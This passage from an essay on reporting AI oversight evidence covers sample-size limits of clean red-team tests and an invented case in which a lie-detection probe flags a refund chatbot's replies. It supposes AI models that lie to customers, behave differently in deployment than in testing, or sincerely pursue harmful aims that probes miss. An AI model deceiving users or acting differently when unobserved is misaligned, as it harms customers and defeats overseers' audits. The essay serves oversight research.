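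Auditors can also easily count trials as independent when they are not. If an auditor writes 30 templates and makes ten versions of each, the answers within a template will tend to agree. With a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction would count the 300 conversations as about 158 independent ones, which roughly doubles the limit. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. The auditor must also choose the sample size in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that stopping when the results look good requires a different calculation.

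Published zeros often lack these details. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares leading developers' reported results. An OpenAI figure is based on repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure is based on different tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, so the two numbers can't be used in the same formula.

Neither the 1% limit nor the 2% limit holds if the model behaves differently in deployment. A chatbot that lies only to customers who threaten to sue would pass all 300 tests if none contained such a threat. Kaur shows that a clean test places no upper limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption that connects the two settings.

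The tool's recall may change as well. An auditor can estimate recall with a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Developers routinely build such models, but according to Kaur, almost none report how often their procedure catches them. A positive control may also be easier to catch than a model that developed the problem on its own. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can use a lie as a test case only if they can already show that it is a lie. The measured recall therefore excludes the lies that nobody knows how to detect, which an overseer has most reason to fear.

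### One finding for three readers

In this invented case, a developer trains a probe to detect knowing falsehoods and runs it on 20,000 customer conversations with a chatbot about refunds. The probe flags 240. A careless summary would be "The chatbot lied to 240 customers". The table shows how to word the finding instead for a technical auditor, for a regulator deciding whether to investigate, and for a court hearing one customer's claim.

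| | Technical auditor | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Linear probe on layer 40, averaged over each reply, threshold fixed in advance | Software compared the model's internal activity in each reply with its activity during known lies | Software scored the disputed reply by its resemblance to known lies |
| **Scope** | Version 3.1, refund conversations, October 2026: 240 of 20,000 flagged | One version, one topic and one month: 240 of 20,000 conversations flagged | The reply of 14 October to the claimant, from version 3.1 |
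| **Error rate** | In 1,000 held-out refund conversations, flagged 80 of 100 lies and 9 of 900 honest replies, including 3 of 15 honest mistakes | In tests, it missed one lie in five. Most of the 240 flags are probably false alarms | In tests, 80 of 100 lies scored this high, and so did 3 of 15 honest mistakes |
| **Corroboration** | Refund records contradicted 12 of 60 randomly chosen flags (20%; 95% interval 11% to 32%) | Refund records showed that 12 of 60 flagged replies were false | The claimant's refund record shows that the reply was false |
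| **Alternative readings** | The model misread the record, or the probe reacted to customers' accusations. No steering test yet | The model may have made mistakes instead of lying | The model may have misread the record |
| **Source** | Developer trained the probe and chose the conversations. Auditor reran it on saved activations | The developer built the tool and chose the conversations. An outside auditor reran it and got the same flags | The defendant built the software. An independent expert reran it |
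| **What follows** | Check the other 180 flags and test more honest mistakes | Reason to request the other 180 conversations. No basis yet for stating how often the model lies | Weak support for a lie over a mistake. No opinion on intent |

The error-rate row gives each reader a different number because their questions differ. The auditor wants to know how well the probe separates lies from all honest replies, and it flags lies about 80 times as often as honest replies. In court, the refund record already shows that the reply was false, so the remaining question is whether the model lied or made a mistake. The probe flags lies only about four times as often as honest mistakes, and even that estimate is uncertain because it is based on just 15 mistakes. The 1% false-positive rate is correct for honest replies as a whole, but an expert who quoted it in court would be using the wrong comparison,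 because it doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest mistakes.

The regulator's version avoids technical terms but keeps the weak points, including who built the tool, and it ends with a decision. Orgad and colleagues recommend that interpretability work name its intended audience and the decision it should support. If a finding has no decision attached, readers may supply their own, such as imposing a fine after seeing the number 240.

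### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Present evidence can support **opening an inquiry**. A flag with a 9% chance of being right justifies a step if missing a real case would be at least 10.5 times as bad as taking the step needlessly. Asking a developer for records easily meets that condition. The overseer should keep the inquiry confidential at this stage, since publicity would turn a minor step into an accusation.

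Interpretability evidence is best suited to **directing further tests**. An auditor can use a feature or text explanation to decide which topic to ask about or which training files to search, and a wrong lead wastes only time. Because time is limited, an auditor who gets 1,000 flags from the tool in a two-week audit should first read a random sample to estimate what share is worth pursuing.

**Supporting a finding** is harder. Internal evidence can strengthen a finding about what a model did, provided that the other evidence is enough to support the finding on its own. In the refund case, a regulator could find from the records that the chatbot made false statements, and mention that the auditor used the probe to locate them. A finding about what the model believed would rest mainly on the internal evidence, so the regulator should go no further than "consistent with" unless the tool has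 measured error rates on similar cases and a separate method agrees. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that probes could meet this standard for some direct questions, such as whether a model has a particular goal.

**Clearing a model** is not possible with present evidence. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will help as one tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support statements such as "model M does not believe it has goal G, with probability ≥ 95%". They consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods. Even a perfect lie detector would not be enough, because a model can pursue harmful aims without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that a model that sincerely believes its harmful aims are right may show no sign of deception.

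The auditing games allow a rough estimate of how much a failed search lowers the chance that a model has a problem. With an NLA, Anthropic's AI auditor found the root cause of a planted problem in at most 15% of attempts. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a similar problem, and an auditor with a 15% success rate finds nothing. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to about 8.6%.

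It is reasonable to count clean interpretability results when deciding whether to release a model, because the behavioural tests that would otherwise settle the decision also have gaps. The weight given to these results should depend on how reliably the method detects known problems. For example, a board can record that a search which catches 80% of known lies found none in 300 refund conversations, and take some reassurance from it. It should not shorten this to "the model is honest" or cite it as a reason to drop other safeguards.

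### If nobody reads the caveats

The best objection to careful wording is that busy people skip it. Yoo's language model cited evidence from the wrong passage and rarely warned about it, even though every entry came with a caveat. Human readers may do better, but the Mythos headlines give little reason to expect that. Adding more caveats would make the reports longer, and people would probably read them less.

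A fixed format is a better remedy because an omission becomes visible. A reader won't notice that a four-page narrative never mentions the false-positive rate, but will notice an empty box labelled "false-positive rate". Several groups have proposed formats since 2025:

- McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer developers a three-page template for reporting evaluations, with model answers. It covers chemical and biological tests so far.
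- Kaur's template for clean red-team results has 22 fields, including the unit of a trial, the catch rate on a positive control and the strongest claim that the result permits.
- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for explicit guidance on valid and invalid interpretations, and for a record of any unresolved dispute about what the results mean.
- *Transparent AI* (2025) includes a section in which developers describe their interpretability method and justify choosing it.
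- NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a documentation standard with templates for data sets and models. It discusses the trade-off between informing readers and staying comprehensible.

Government bodies have also issued more general advice. The Canadian government page *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, asks evaluators to state what an evaluation is for and where people should use it. Guidance on the UK AISI website says non-specialists should be able to understand the key parts of an evaluation report.

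None of these appears to be a standard for mechanistic evidence about a frontier model. Kaur names interpretability findings as a next step for the method. Until someone writes such a standard, the seven rows of the refund table would make a reasonable one-page form, with the technical details attached. Brundage and colleagues would add anything the auditor could not examine and why, such as the company refusing access. That belongs under scope.

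A form is not enough. Yoo's evidence had a fixed format, and the model still misused it. A developer can also fill in every box with numbers from the wrong data set, such as a 1% false-positive rate measured on everyday chat for use in a fraud investigation. Someone else usually has to catch this kind of error because the overseer can't.

That person should be a technical adviser who answers to the overseer, much as a court-appointed expert answers to the judge. The adviser would check that the evidence concerns the right model and the right kind of conversation, then fill in the last row with one sentence stating the strongest claim the evidence supports. The developer could dispute the wording but not replace it. The overseer could then rely on that sentence and question the adviser about it.

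Good advisers will be hard to find, because many people who can run a probe on frontier models work for the companies that build them, or hope to. But checking a form takes less specialised skill than producing the evidence. For example, a statistician with no background in interpretability could have asked which data the 1% figure came from.
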